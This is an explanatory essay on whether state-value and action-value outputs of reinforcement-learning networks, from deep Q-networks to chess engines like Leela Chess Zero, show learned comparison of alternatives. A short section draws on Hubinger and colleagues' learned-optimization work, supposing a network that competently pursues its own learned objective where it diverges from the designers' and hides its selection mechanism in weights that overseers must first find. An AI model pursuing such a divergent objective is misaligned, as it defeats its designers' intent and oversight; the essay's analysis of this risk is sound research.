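# Why state-value heads and Q-value outputs do not show learned comparison

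## What do value outputs compute, and what would count as learned comparison?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a numerical reward. Many neural networks in this field estimate the reward still to come. Some output a single number for the current situation, and others output one for each available action. The surrounding system usually ends up taking the action with the best estimate. Whether these outputs show that the network has learned to compare the alternatives depends on what they compute.

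### Situations, actions and networks

Sutton and Barto (2018) give the standard account in the chapter "Finite Markov Decision Processes" of *Reinforcement Learning*. They call the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. In chess, the state is the position and the actions are the legal moves. The natural reward is +1 for winning the game, −1 for losing it, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

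The agent's task is to maximize its return, the sum of its rewards from now on. In tasks with no natural end this sum could grow without limit, so each step of delay usually shrinks a reward by a fixed factor, the discount rate. The agent acts according to a policy, which gives each action a in each state s a probability, written π(a|s). Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, defines the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

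A table with one entry per state is enough for a small problem, but chess has far too many positions, so a neural network has to estimate the quantities instead. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a network with a typical structure. Its input is 52 eight-by-eight grids of numbers that encode the pieces, recent moves and details such as castling rights. Fourteen blocks of shared layers, together called the trunk (Braun's word is backbone), process this input. Several heads, which are small final parts of the network, each turn the trunk's result into one kind of output. The policy head scores 1,880 possible moves; a fixed step then removes the illegal ones and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. The value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and the chess program uses the win probability minus the loss probability as its single number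 for the position. One run of the network from input to outputs is called a forward pass.

The policy and value heads take the same features as input, and training uses the errors of both to adjust the trunk they share. But the value head does not take the policy head's move scores as input. Its output is a separate prediction about the position as a whole.

### State values and action values

The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy from there on. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and follows the policy after that. An average connects them:

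V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

A state's value is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. Both kinds of value therefore depend on the policy, and the same state can have very different values under different policies. In Sutton and Barto's example of a 25-square grid world, the best square is worth 8.8 to an agent that moves at random and 24.4 to an optimal one.

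Values under the best possible policy carry a star. V*(s) is the largest expected return that any policy can achieve from s, and Q*(s,a) is the largest that any policy can achieve after a first action a. An agent that acts optimally puts no probability on inferior actions, so a maximum takes the place of the average:

V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s,a)

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) derives the equations for optimal values by this substitution. A related operation, argmax, returns the action with the largest score instead of the score itself. An agent that always takes the argmax of Q* acts optimally.

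Take a state with three actions worth Q = (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), and let the task end after this one choice, so that later behaviour cannot alter the three numbers. A policy that takes the actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 gives

V = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02 + 0.56 + 0.05 = 0.63

Always taking the best action gives 0.7. (In a longer task, a switch to a better policy would in general change the Q values too, because they include everything the agent does afterwards. Holding them fixed keeps the arithmetic clean.)

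Now suppose a network outputs only the 0.63. A state in which all three actions are worth 0.63 has the same value, and so does a state with a single legal action worth 0.63. We can't tell from the number which action is best, how much worse the others are, or whether there are any others. The same is true of the optimal value, 0.7, which is the value of the best action but doesn't identify that action.

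*Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes choosing an action with V* as a one-step search. For each action, the agent works out the reward and the states that could follow, and looks up the values of those states. It then takes the action with the best total. This requires knowing what each action leads to. If a network computes the values, the search also needs a forward pass for each resulting state and something outside those passes to compare the results. Q* makes the search unnecessary because it already gives each action a value, so the agent only has to take the action with the largest. When a network has one output per action, what picks the largest output is a separate question.

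A network can output V(s) accurately without computing action values, even though V(s) equals a weighted sum of them. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent can estimate V(s) by keeping, for each state, an average of the returns that followed its visits there. The average converges on V(s) as the number of visits grows, and the calculation uses no action values. Braun's value head learns in a similar way. Its target is chiefly the result of the finished game, with a small contribution from the value that search had found for the position. A head could get a long way towards predicting that target by learning that the side with an extra rook usually wins. The argument that accurate outputs require action values is stronger for V*, which is defined as a maximum over them, because training can target a maximum directly. That version needs a separate answer.

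### Three conditions

A claim that a network has learned to compare ought to be one that somebody could check against the inside of the network. Learned comparison, in the sense that matters here, requires that

- the network's internal activity carries evaluations of more than one option for the same decision;
- a selection stage reads those evaluations and turns them into a choice, so that a change in an evaluation can change which option wins;
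- both the evaluations and the selection stage arose in training, and nobody put them there by design.

A network that forms one evaluation and acts on it has nothing to compare. A network could also carry several evaluations that no later layer uses, and produce its action some other way. Researchers might still recover those evaluations with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from internal activity.

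The condition on origin most often rules a system out. Braun's complete chess program does compare moves. At each step of its tree search, it adds each move's value found so far to a bonus for promising moves that it has seldom explored, then follows the move with the largest total. But that rule is C++ code outside the network rather than a product of training. It is a built-in comparison, meaning one that the designers supply through the output format, a fixed formula in the network, or code around the network.

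A comparison that happens inside the forward pass is not necessarily learned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) mentions TreeQN, whose network computes action values partly by running a tree search over internal representations of states. TreeQN's designers built this search into the network.

### Look-ahead and good play

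Look-ahead means representing future events, such as moves later in the game, and using them for the present decision. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found it in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They tested the network without the engine's search, giving it one forward pass per position, on about 22,500 puzzles that a weaker network could not solve. A probe identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with about 15% for probes on a randomly initialised copy of the network. The network also uses this information to choose its move. When they replaced the activity on the square where the later move would land with activity from a slightly altered position, the probability of the correct first move fell, on average by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%.

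All of this concerns a single line of play. A network can follow one continuation without comparing it with another, and Jenner and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same engine's network considers multiple possible move sequences. Showing learned comparison would also require evidence that the network evaluates these sequences and that some later stage selects among them.

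*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) claims that learned priors, roughly the general tendencies picked up in training, override look-ahead in a chess-playing network. If that is right, a network can represent a winning continuation and still play a different move.

Strong play is even weaker evidence of learned comparison. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches possible outputs, policies, plans or similar for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system fits this definition depends on the algorithm it runs, so its behaviour alone cannot settle the question. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search. Its designer did the searching earlier, by looking through possible objects for one that would hold the water in.

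The example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits Abram Demski with much of it. Filan argues against a test that counts a system as optimising a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. He also gives a more complicated example, his own liver. Without it he would earn nothing, and it is hard to think of any change in its workings that would make him much richer, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance. He later noticed that the test also excludes some genuine optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he constructs such cases using a pattern from moral philosophy, in which a standby would have brought about the same result anyway.

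A strong chess network may resemble the bottle cap. Training searched through possible weights for ones that yield good moves, and that search accounts for the good moves whether or not the network itself searches.

### Why the difference matters

Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with safety. A network that selects by its own objective may keep pursuing it competently where it diverges from the one its designers trained for. They imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might go for the red objects.

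Value outputs make such cases easy to misjudge because the value looks like an objective that the system represents and the argmax looks like a search, and both are part of the definition. An engineer can read, change or remove a comparison written in code, but if the comparison is in the weights, somebody has to find it first and then examine the evaluation it uses.

Learned comparison requires less than optimization in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The network must select among options it has evaluated, but it doesn't need a procedure that generates them, and researchers disagree about where search begins. The relevance of learned comparison to safety is also uncertain. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. Filan wrote in a later review of his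 own post that he knew of no definition of optimization that one could check against a system's mechanism. That is a reason to start with learned comparison, which can at least be broken into parts that an experiment could look for.

Neither state-value nor action-value outputs show that a network has learned to compare alternatives. A state-value output does not score alternatives, and a set of action-value outputs yields a choice only because designers gave each action an output and wrote code that picks the action with the largest value.

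Value outputs alone do not show that a network has learned comparison, but its weights may still implement it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently expressive network with action-value outputs could learn on its own something like the tree search that TreeQN's designers built in. Its outputs would have the same format as those of a network that had learned no such search.

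## Who does the comparing when a network outputs one value per action?

The best-known design with one output per action is the deep Q-network. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained it to play video games from screen pixels. Most later work builds on the version Mnih's group published in *Nature* in 2015.

### From the screen to the joystick

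The network's input is the last four frames of the game, in grey and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. In the 2015 version, three convolutional layers (which apply small filters across the whole image) and one fully connected layer turn the frames into a list of numbers, h. This is the trunk's activity. A last layer then computes one output for each action a, as a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant:

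Qₐ = wₐ · h + bₐ

Atari games have between 3 and 18 actions, so the network has between 3 and 18 such outputs. Code outside the network picks the action. During training it picks at random with some probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the largest output. (Some earlier networks took a candidate action as an input instead, and so needed a separate forward pass for each one.)

Suppose the trunk's activity is just h = (1, 2), the game has two actions, and the constants are zero. Let the learned weights be w_left = (0.5, 0.1) and w_right = (0.2, 0.3). Then

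Q_left = 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7

Q_right = 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8

The agent's code finds that 0.8 is larger and moves the agent right. This choice depends on a difference of 0.1, but no unit in the network has to represent that difference. The network computes each output from h alone, and only the agent's code compares them. If somebody deleted the left output or raised it to 1.0, the right output would still be 0.8, though raising the left output would make the agent go left.

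If we replace argmax in that code with argmin, which returns the action with the smallest score, the agent goes left. In every other situation, it also takes the action that the network scores lowest. This reverses the agent's behaviour without changing any of the network's weights.

A probe could mislead here. Applying the weights (−0.3, 0.2) to h gives exactly 0.1, so a simple probe on the trunk could perfectly recover which action has the higher value and by how much, even though nothing in the network computes either fact.

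The trunk could still contain a mechanism that selects an action and then sets both outputs to match, much as Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such a network could learn a tree search. The outputs would be 0.7 and 0.8 with or without this mechanism.

The training procedure doesn't ask for a comparison between the outputs either, at least not directly. Each update takes one remembered action and moves that action's output towards a target, by shrinking the squared difference between the two. No term in this error concerns the gap between two actions in the same state. The other outputs may shift as well, because all of them depend on the trunk, but that is a side effect. (The target itself contains a maximum over the next state's action values, which raises a separate question about what training does to the weights.)

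In practice, a network can estimate action values accurately and still rank the actions wrongly. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions in a network trained on the game Seaquest. The gap averaged about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. If two actions are worth 15.04 and 15.00 and the network outputs 15.01 and 15.03, each output is within 0.2% of the true value, but the ranking is wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that small amounts of noise in the updates can reorder the actions and make the agent's behaviour switch abruptly. Conversely, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, remark that Q-learning methods can work well even though the action values they estimate are very inaccurate.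 An agent can act well on inaccurate values as long as the best action has the highest estimate.

### A comparison formula inside the network

The outputs do depend on one another in Wang and colleagues' own design, the dueling network, which complicates the answer. After the convolutional layers, the network splits into two streams. One outputs a single number, V, for the state's value. The other outputs an advantage for each action, A(s,a), which is meant to estimate Q(s,a) − V(s), or how much the action's value exceeds the state's. The network then combines the streams into one Q-value per action.

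The obvious way to combine the two streams is to add V to each advantage, but different values of V and A can give the same Q-values. For example, V = 5 with A = (1, 3, 2) and V = 7 with A = (−1, 1, 0) both give (6, 8, 7). Training uses only the sum, so it can't determine how much belongs in each stream. Wang and colleagues warn that in this form the V stream may not be a good estimate of the state value, and report that the plain sum performs poorly.

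Their remedy is to centre the advantages before adding them. One version subtracts the mean advantage:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − mean of all A(s,a′)

The mean of the advantages (1, 3, 2) is 2, so with V = 5 the outputs are (4, 6, 5). Another version of the formula subtracts the largest advantage, 3, and gives (3, 5, 4). V is the average of the Q-values when the formula subtracts the mean, and the largest Q-value when it subtracts the maximum. Wang and colleagues used the mean in all their reported experiments because it made training more stable.

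Centring makes each action's output depend on the advantages of all the actions. If the second advantage rises from 3 to 6, the mean rises to 3 and the outputs go from (4, 6, 5) to (3, 8, 4). The outputs for the first and third actions each drop by 1, although their advantages haven't changed. This happens in the forward pass, and Wang and colleagues stress that they implement the formula as part of the network and not as a separate step. In the version that subtracts the maximum instead of the mean, the network even finds the largest advantage.

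The subtraction in a dueling network isn't a learned comparison, because the designers wrote the formula. It has no weights and works the same way before training starts. It also doesn't choose the action. In any one state it subtracts the same number from every action's score, so the order never changes. The second action has the highest score in (6, 8, 7), (4, 6, 5) and (3, 5, 4). Wang and colleagues note that the advantage stream alone is enough for acting, but code outside the network still has to take the largest output. Even the advantages are relative only because of the subtraction. If the stream produced (101, 103, 102) instead of (1, 3, 2), the final outputs would be the same.

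Wang and colleagues calculated how strongly each stream of their network responds to each pixel in the driving game Enduro. The V stream responds to the horizon, where new cars appear, and to the game score. The advantage stream responds mainly when a car is immediately ahead, which is when steering matters. This result can't show that the network compares one action's score with another's, because the calculation for the advantage stream covers only the output for the leading action.

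The dueling network also played better, beating a single-stream network of similar size on 43 of 57 Atari games. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how often V is trained. Every update adjusts V, whichever action the update concerns, while an update in an ordinary deep Q-network adjusts the value of only one action. A simpler experiment fits this explanation. In a small maze of corridors with 5 actions, both designs learned the correct values at about the same speed. When Wang and colleagues added actions that do nothing, for totals of 10 and 20, the dueling network learned faster. Sharing one value across many similar actions would give this advantage without any comparison among them.

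### How softmax makes moves compete

In a policy head, the usual formula for turning the raw scores, called logits, into probabilities is softmax:

P(a) = exp(logit of a) / sum of exp(logit) over all moves

The softmax denominator is the same for every move and depends on every move's logit. Three moves with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the third logit rises to 2, the probabilities become about 42%, 16% and 42%. The second move loses about a third of its probability although its logit is still 1. This happens in any network with a softmax output, including one with random weights.

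It can make up a large part of an experimental effect. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a policy network of Leela Chess Zero, the engine in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead. In one position, White can checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8%, a pawn capture on g7 35.8%, and a queen capture on d7 26.1%. When Lin and colleagues removed the contribution of one internal feature, which registers White's pawn on g2, the checkmate rose to 90.6% and the other two moves fell to 1.2% and 0.28%, respectively.

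It is tempting to read this as the network dropping two options in favour of a third. The logits allow a closer look:

| Move | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 2.04 | 3.53 | 28.8% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 | −0.79 | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −2.24 | 26.1% | 0.28% |

Softmax alone could have produced most of the rise in the checkmate's probability. If the checkmate's logit had stayed at 2.04 and only the two rival logits had fallen, softmax would still have raised that probability to about 72%.

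The logits themselves also moved in different directions, one up and two down. Softmax can't account for that, but a common cause can. Lin and colleagues trace the feature's influence to whether White's queen seems protected and which squares near White's king seem open to attack. Facts like these affect each move separately, so a change to one of them can raise one move's score and lower two others without any score influencing another.

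One way around the problem is to measure logits instead of probabilities. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, does this for Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players. Its policy covers 4,352 possible moves, and Litman points out that a move's logit, unlike its probability, has a meaning independent of the alternatives. He therefore records how much a single move's logit changes when he removes part of the network. However, adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a change in one logit might be part of a shift that doesn't affect play. The difference between two moves' logits avoids both problems, because neither a common shift nor a third move affects it.

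### Almost any policy can pass for a comparison of values

There is a more ambitious argument for finding comparison in a softmax policy. It holds that the logits are action values and that the policy consists in comparing them. The mathematics behind it comes from entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. A number called the temperature, τ, sets the size of the bonus. Under this objective, the best policy is a softmax over action values. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, set it out (they write λ for τ),

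π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ)

where V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ) is the "soft" state value, which includes the bonus. Taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

An agent that has correct soft action values and applies this formula does compare them. But the formula can also be inverted for any policy, since multiplying the policy's log-probabilities by τ and adding any V gives "action values" that reproduce the policy.

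A program can ignore its input and pick among three actions with fixed probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The task ends after one choice, and the temperature τ is 1. If the state value V is 0, the program's action values are the logarithms of its probabilities, (−0.69, −1.20, −1.61). If V is 10, they are (9.31, 8.80, 8.39). Both sets yield the same policy. The program does not evaluate its actions, yet it qualifies as an optimal agent that compares three action values.

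Cao and colleagues prove that the same holds in tasks of any length. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v(s) whatever. Then exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal and v its value function:

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here γ is the discount rate and E[v(s′)] is the expected value of v in the next state. An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] = τ log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting this into the softmax formula gives back π, so the reward formula works. We can choose v freely because the policy doesn't fully determine the rewards. Three actions in a state have three rewards, but their probabilities must sum to one, so the policy fixes only two numbers. This leaves one free number for each state.

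If we choose v = 0, the reward for an action is τ times the logarithm of the probability that the policy already gives it, so explaining the policy as the pursuit of that reward is circular. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds all the other rewards from this one. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods for inferring rewards in effect treat the value function as constant, which means assuming an agent that looks only at its next reward. The same policy therefore fits a short-sighted agent and, with a different v, a far-sighted one. Because the description fits both agents as well as the dice-rolling program, we cannot use it to infer the mechanism.

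The result does not cover a policy that always takes its top action, because such a policy gives the other actions zero probability and the formula does not apply. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this kind of policy reveals which action has the highest value but nothing about the size of the differences. The result still applies to softmax policies, because softmax never gives exactly zero probability to an option it covers. More data can also help. Cao and colleagues show how to recover the reward up to a constant from an agent's behaviour under two discount rates or in sufficiently different environments. But their method assumes that the agent acts optimally for some reward, and it does not show how the agent produces its choices.

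Researchers have applied the same equation to language models, treating each next token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. *From r to Q* (2024) concludes that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though that reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. That includes a model with random weights, so the equation alone doesn't show what training has built. *LC-ERD* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model trained to predict text "implicitly constructs a reward function in its logit space". The mathematics doesn't support this claim if "constructs" refers to something the model does internally. A reward that would justify the model's predictions exists, but it would exist for any mechanism that made the same predictions.

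*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the equation more cautiously, as a reason to look inside models for neurons that predict value, and says the argument is not a rigorous proof. A designer who wants the logits to be the action values of one particular reward has to train the model to produce them. *ShiQ* (2025) designs a loss function for this purpose and finds that the most direct version needs changes to suit language models.

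Schulman and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the training method tells us whether a network's outputs are evaluations or mere tendencies to act. They compare soft Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate action values, with policy-gradient training, which directly raises the probability of actions that turned out well. If the agent samples its actions from the softmax policy, the update for the action values splits exactly into a policy-gradient update and an update for a state-value estimate. Actor-critic methods combine the same two updates, using one output to choose actions and another to estimate state value. Schulman and colleagues also built a Q-learning method that closely matched the learning of a standard actor-critic on Atari games. The same weight changes can therefore be described as Q-learning or as actor-critic training, and calling the outputs Q-values adds no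 comparison to the network.

### Separate pathways for separate moves

We can find out whether candidate moves interact in the trained layers only by examining those layers. Lin and colleagues replaced the layers of their chess network with sparse approximations, which break the computation into thousands of features that are easier to interpret. For a given move, they removed each active feature's contribution in turn and recorded the change in the move's probability. The most influential features make up what they call the move's reasoning pathway. They link two features if removing the earlier one changes the later one.

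These pathways contain features that correspond to recognisable chess concepts. In the position with the checkmate on h7, one feature marks the squares that Black's rook defends, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activity to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of the checkmating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. This is decent evidence that the network assesses the move on its tactical merits.

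They compared the pathways of the network's top two moves across many positions. Path overlap is the number of features in both pathways divided by the number in at least one, with each pathway cut to its 100 most influential features. The last column below converts the percentages into a rough count.

| Positions | Path overlap | Shared features, of 100 per move |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
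| Confident (the top two probabilities are far apart) | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Confused (the top two probabilities are close) | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Randomly chosen features, for reference | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The other two metrics measure causal effects. Path cohesion is the average relative change in a later feature when the researchers remove an earlier feature of the same pathway. Path coupling is the same average when the two features belong to different pathways. In confident positions, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%, so removing a feature affects later features that serve the same move far more than those that serve the rival move.

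Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning and call it "consistent with the inductive bias of its policy head architecture". An inductive bias is a tendency in what a network learns that comes from its design. This policy head computes each move's logit from the network's activity at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it goes to. Moves that involve different squares therefore get their logits from different parts of the network's activity. Lin and colleagues also found that the influential features concentrate on those two squares in the later layers, and that nearly all the influence is there by the last layer.

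The network appears to hold evaluations of several moves, as the first condition for learned comparison requires, but the visible competition between them comes from softmax. Coupling is an obvious place to look for a strong learned interaction between the top two moves, and it is very low in confident positions.

That is some evidence against a large comparison mechanism in those positions, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Two pathways of 100 features each contain 10,000 cross-pairs. If 50 of those pairs carried a comparison, each with an effect of 100%, they would add only 0.5 percentage points to the average. Confident positions may also be the wrong place to look, since a comparison would matter most when two moves are close. Overlap is higher in confused positions, but Lin and colleagues select features by their effect on probability, and softmax couples probabilities most strongly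 when they are close. If two moves have 45% each, raising one logit by 0.1 lowers the other move's probability by about two percentage points. If they have 95% and 3%, it lowers it by about 0.3. If features count for lowering a move's probability as well as for raising it, part of the extra overlap could come from softmax itself. Lin and colleagues did not set out to find a selection stage, and they studied only one network.

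### Where does the system end?

Someone might object that separating the network from the argmax is arbitrary. A deep Q-network doesn't play Atari without its argmax. On this view, the network and the code together make up the system that plays, and that system compares actions because it scores several and takes the best one.

The whole agent, meaning the network plus the rule that selects an action from its outputs, does compare actions, and for many purposes it is the right thing to study. In Sutton and Barto's terms, the selection code belongs to the agent because it isn't part of the environment, so a claim about the agent's behaviour covers both the code and the network. Most safety questions about a deployed agent also concern the whole. Anyone who wants to know whether it will take a harmful action has to examine the selection rule as well as the network, even if a programmer wrote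 the rule. For example, replacing argmax with argmin would make the agent choose the action with the lowest value instead of the highest, with no change to the network.

The objection is also right that where the network ends is partly a matter of convention. Wang and colleagues count their centring formula as part of the network, and an engineer could just as well write argmax as a final layer. The network would then output an action, but nothing important would have changed. This is why the conditions for learned comparison are about where the selection stage came from, and its location isn't decisive.

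The objection doesn't establish what training put into the weights. Mnih and colleagues' algorithm begins by filling the network with random weights, and the same rule for taking the largest output applies from the first episode. The outputs are meaningless at that point, but the whole system already compares them the same way it will after training. Training changes the numbers that go into the comparison. Because the system compares outputs before it has learned anything, the comparison it makes after training is not evidence that it learned to compare.

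Training does determine which action wins, as a defender of the objection could point out. In the two-action example, the learned weights make the right-hand output exceed the left-hand one by −0.3h₁ + 0.2h₂, and that expression determines every choice the agent makes. In this sense the agent's preferences are in its weights, but the same is true of any trained policy, including one that amounts to a stored table of situations and responses. Learned preferences therefore do not show whether the agent has learned to compare actions.

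Where the comparison happens matters if an engineer reuses the trained trunk in a different system without the argmax. If the only comparison was in the code, the new system gets evaluations with nothing to select among them. If training had built a selection mechanism into the trunk, the new system would inherit it, and the mechanism could keep favouring one option over another even though the system's designers had written no selection step.

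## What do chess networks show when the outside comparison is changed?

Chess makes it easy to change the code that turns a network's outputs into moves, because the rules determine every legal move and the position it leads to. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared several versions of this code in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that relies on search, to estimate the chance of winning in each position and after each legal move. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates in a single forward pass. The largest solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so memory can't explain the result.

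### Three ways to turn predictions into moves

Ruoss and colleagues' main network predicts action values. Unlike a deep Q-network, it takes a single candidate move as input along with the position. It outputs probabilities for 128 equal ranges, or bins, of win percentage, and the move's score is the probability-weighted average of the bins. To play, code outside the network runs a forward pass for each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest score.

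A second network receives only a position and predicts its state value. The outside code tries each legal move and runs the network once on each resulting position. It is then the opponent's turn, so the score is the opponent's chance of winning, and the code picks the move with the lowest score. If three moves lead to positions that score 40%, 55% and 70%, it plays the first.

The third network learns by behavioural cloning, which means copying an expert's choices. The expert here is Stockfish, and the network is trained to predict the move it rated highest. In one pass, the network outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves, and the code plays the most probable legal one.

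The action-value and state-value players score each candidate move in a separate pass through the network. These passes share weights but not activations, so the pass for one move cannot affect another move's score, and the final comparison must happen outside the network.

The state-value player is the clearer case. Its input describes the position after the move and contains almost no history, so a forward pass doesn't have access to the position in which the choice arose. The action-value network does receive that position and could in principle evaluate the other moves too. But its training target is the win percentage after the given move, which doesn't depend on how good the other moves are, so training doesn't reward it for evaluating them.

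The outside code also supplies the list of legal moves. When Ruoss and colleagues removed that list, the behavioural cloning network's preferred move was legal in 99.5% of ordinary test positions, and the action-value network's in 0.5%. The action-value network solves hard puzzles when the code compares only legal moves, but training never adjusted its scores for illegal moves, so those scores are meaningless and some are high.

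### How much of the difference comes from the data

Ruoss and colleagues trained a small version of each network, with 9 million parameters, on a million games. They measured the share of puzzles each network solved and used Kendall's τ to compare its ranking of the legal moves with Stockfish's. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They also had the three networks play each other and calculated Elo ratings. A player rated 100 Elo points higher can expect to score about 64% in a match.

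| Training target | Puzzles solved | Kendall's τ | Elo lead over cloning, same games | Elo lead over cloning, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | 0.259 | 492 | 252 |
| State value | 77.5% | 0.215 | 257 | 264 |
| Behavioural cloning | 65.7% | 0.116 | 0 | 0 |

The two players that leave the whole comparison to outside code do best, but the first three columns of results are not a fair test because the networks had different numbers of training examples. A million games yield about 1.6 billion action values, since every legal move counts as an example, but only about 55 million state values or best moves. Ruoss and colleagues therefore retrained all three networks on 40 million examples each, and the last column shows those results.

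When the players are trained on equal amounts of data, the action-value player's 235-point lead over the state-value player disappears, and its lead over behavioural cloning falls by about half. The state-value player's lead over cloning doesn't shrink, which makes sense because those two had almost the same amount of data to begin with. The action-value network still ranks the full list of moves better than the state-value network, even though each of its training examples concerns only one move.

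A gap of roughly 250 points remains between cloning and the other two. Ruoss and colleagues' main hypothesis is that a cloning example contains less information because it records only the best move, not how good each move was. They suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. The number of passes is another possible cause. The cloning player runs one pass to choose a move and the others run about 30, so the ablation changes both the training target and the outside comparison.

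### One network, two players

We can hold the training fixed by choosing moves from different heads of the same network. Ruoss and colleagues did this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and with Leela's T82 network. The policy-only player runs the network once and plays the most probable move, while the value-only player runs it once for every legal move and compares the resulting values in outside code.

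Two later papers on the Chessformer, a transformer design for Leela, repeat the comparison. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) tests a version with 243 million parameters, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer one.

| Network | Policy-only Elo | Value-only Elo | Value-only lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Ruoss and colleagues) | 1777 | 1992 | 215 |
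| Leela T82 (Ruoss and colleagues) | 2292 | 2418 | 126 |
| Chessformer (Monroe and Chalmers) | 2347 | 2385 | 38 |
| Chessformer (Monroe and colleagues) | 2374 | 2466 | 92 |

T82 is a transformer, although Ruoss and colleagues describe it as a convolutional network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which studies T82's internals, reports 15 transformer layers with 24 attention heads each. The confusion may come from Leela Chess Zero's download page, *Best Networks*, which lists every network's size in "filters" and "blocks", the usual terms for convolutional networks.

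The value-only player does better in every row, and Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) puts its usual advantage on puzzles at about 150 points. But code outside the network gives this player a one-move search. Monroe and Chalmers acknowledge this when they describe their value-only player as "emulating a search of depth 1". The search takes about 30 passes through the network per move, while the policy-only player needs one. In Ruoss and colleagues' timings, T82 took 117 milliseconds per move as a value-only player and 4 as a policy-only player.

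The value-only player's search is also crude. Leela's normal tree search, limited to 400 simulations, took about the same time (116 milliseconds) and reached 2,858 points, 440 more than the value-only player. (The value-only code was slow because it ran its passes one after another.) With much larger budgets, outside search can contribute far more than everything else. Braun's network rose from 1,658 points on policy alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

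The leads in the table don't measure the outside comparison alone, because switching players also changes which head is used. Leela's policy head is trained to predict how often a search visited each move, and its value head is trained to predict who won, so the two can favor different moves. The equal-data result is also evidence against attributing the leads entirely to the one-move search. Ruoss and colleagues' action-value network has to compute a move's consequences itself, yet it matched the state-value network, which receives the position after the move from the outside code.

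A cleaner test changes the selection rule but keeps the head and the number of passes the same. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports such a test on a released Leela network of the Chessformer type. One player sampled moves from the policy head's probabilities. Another sharpened those probabilities before sampling, more strongly when the value head was confident about the result of the game. In one endgame, only one of 24 moves gives checkmate. The policy head gave that move 68.7%, and gave 26.6% to a check that doesn't mate. Sharpening raised the mating move's probability to practically 100%.

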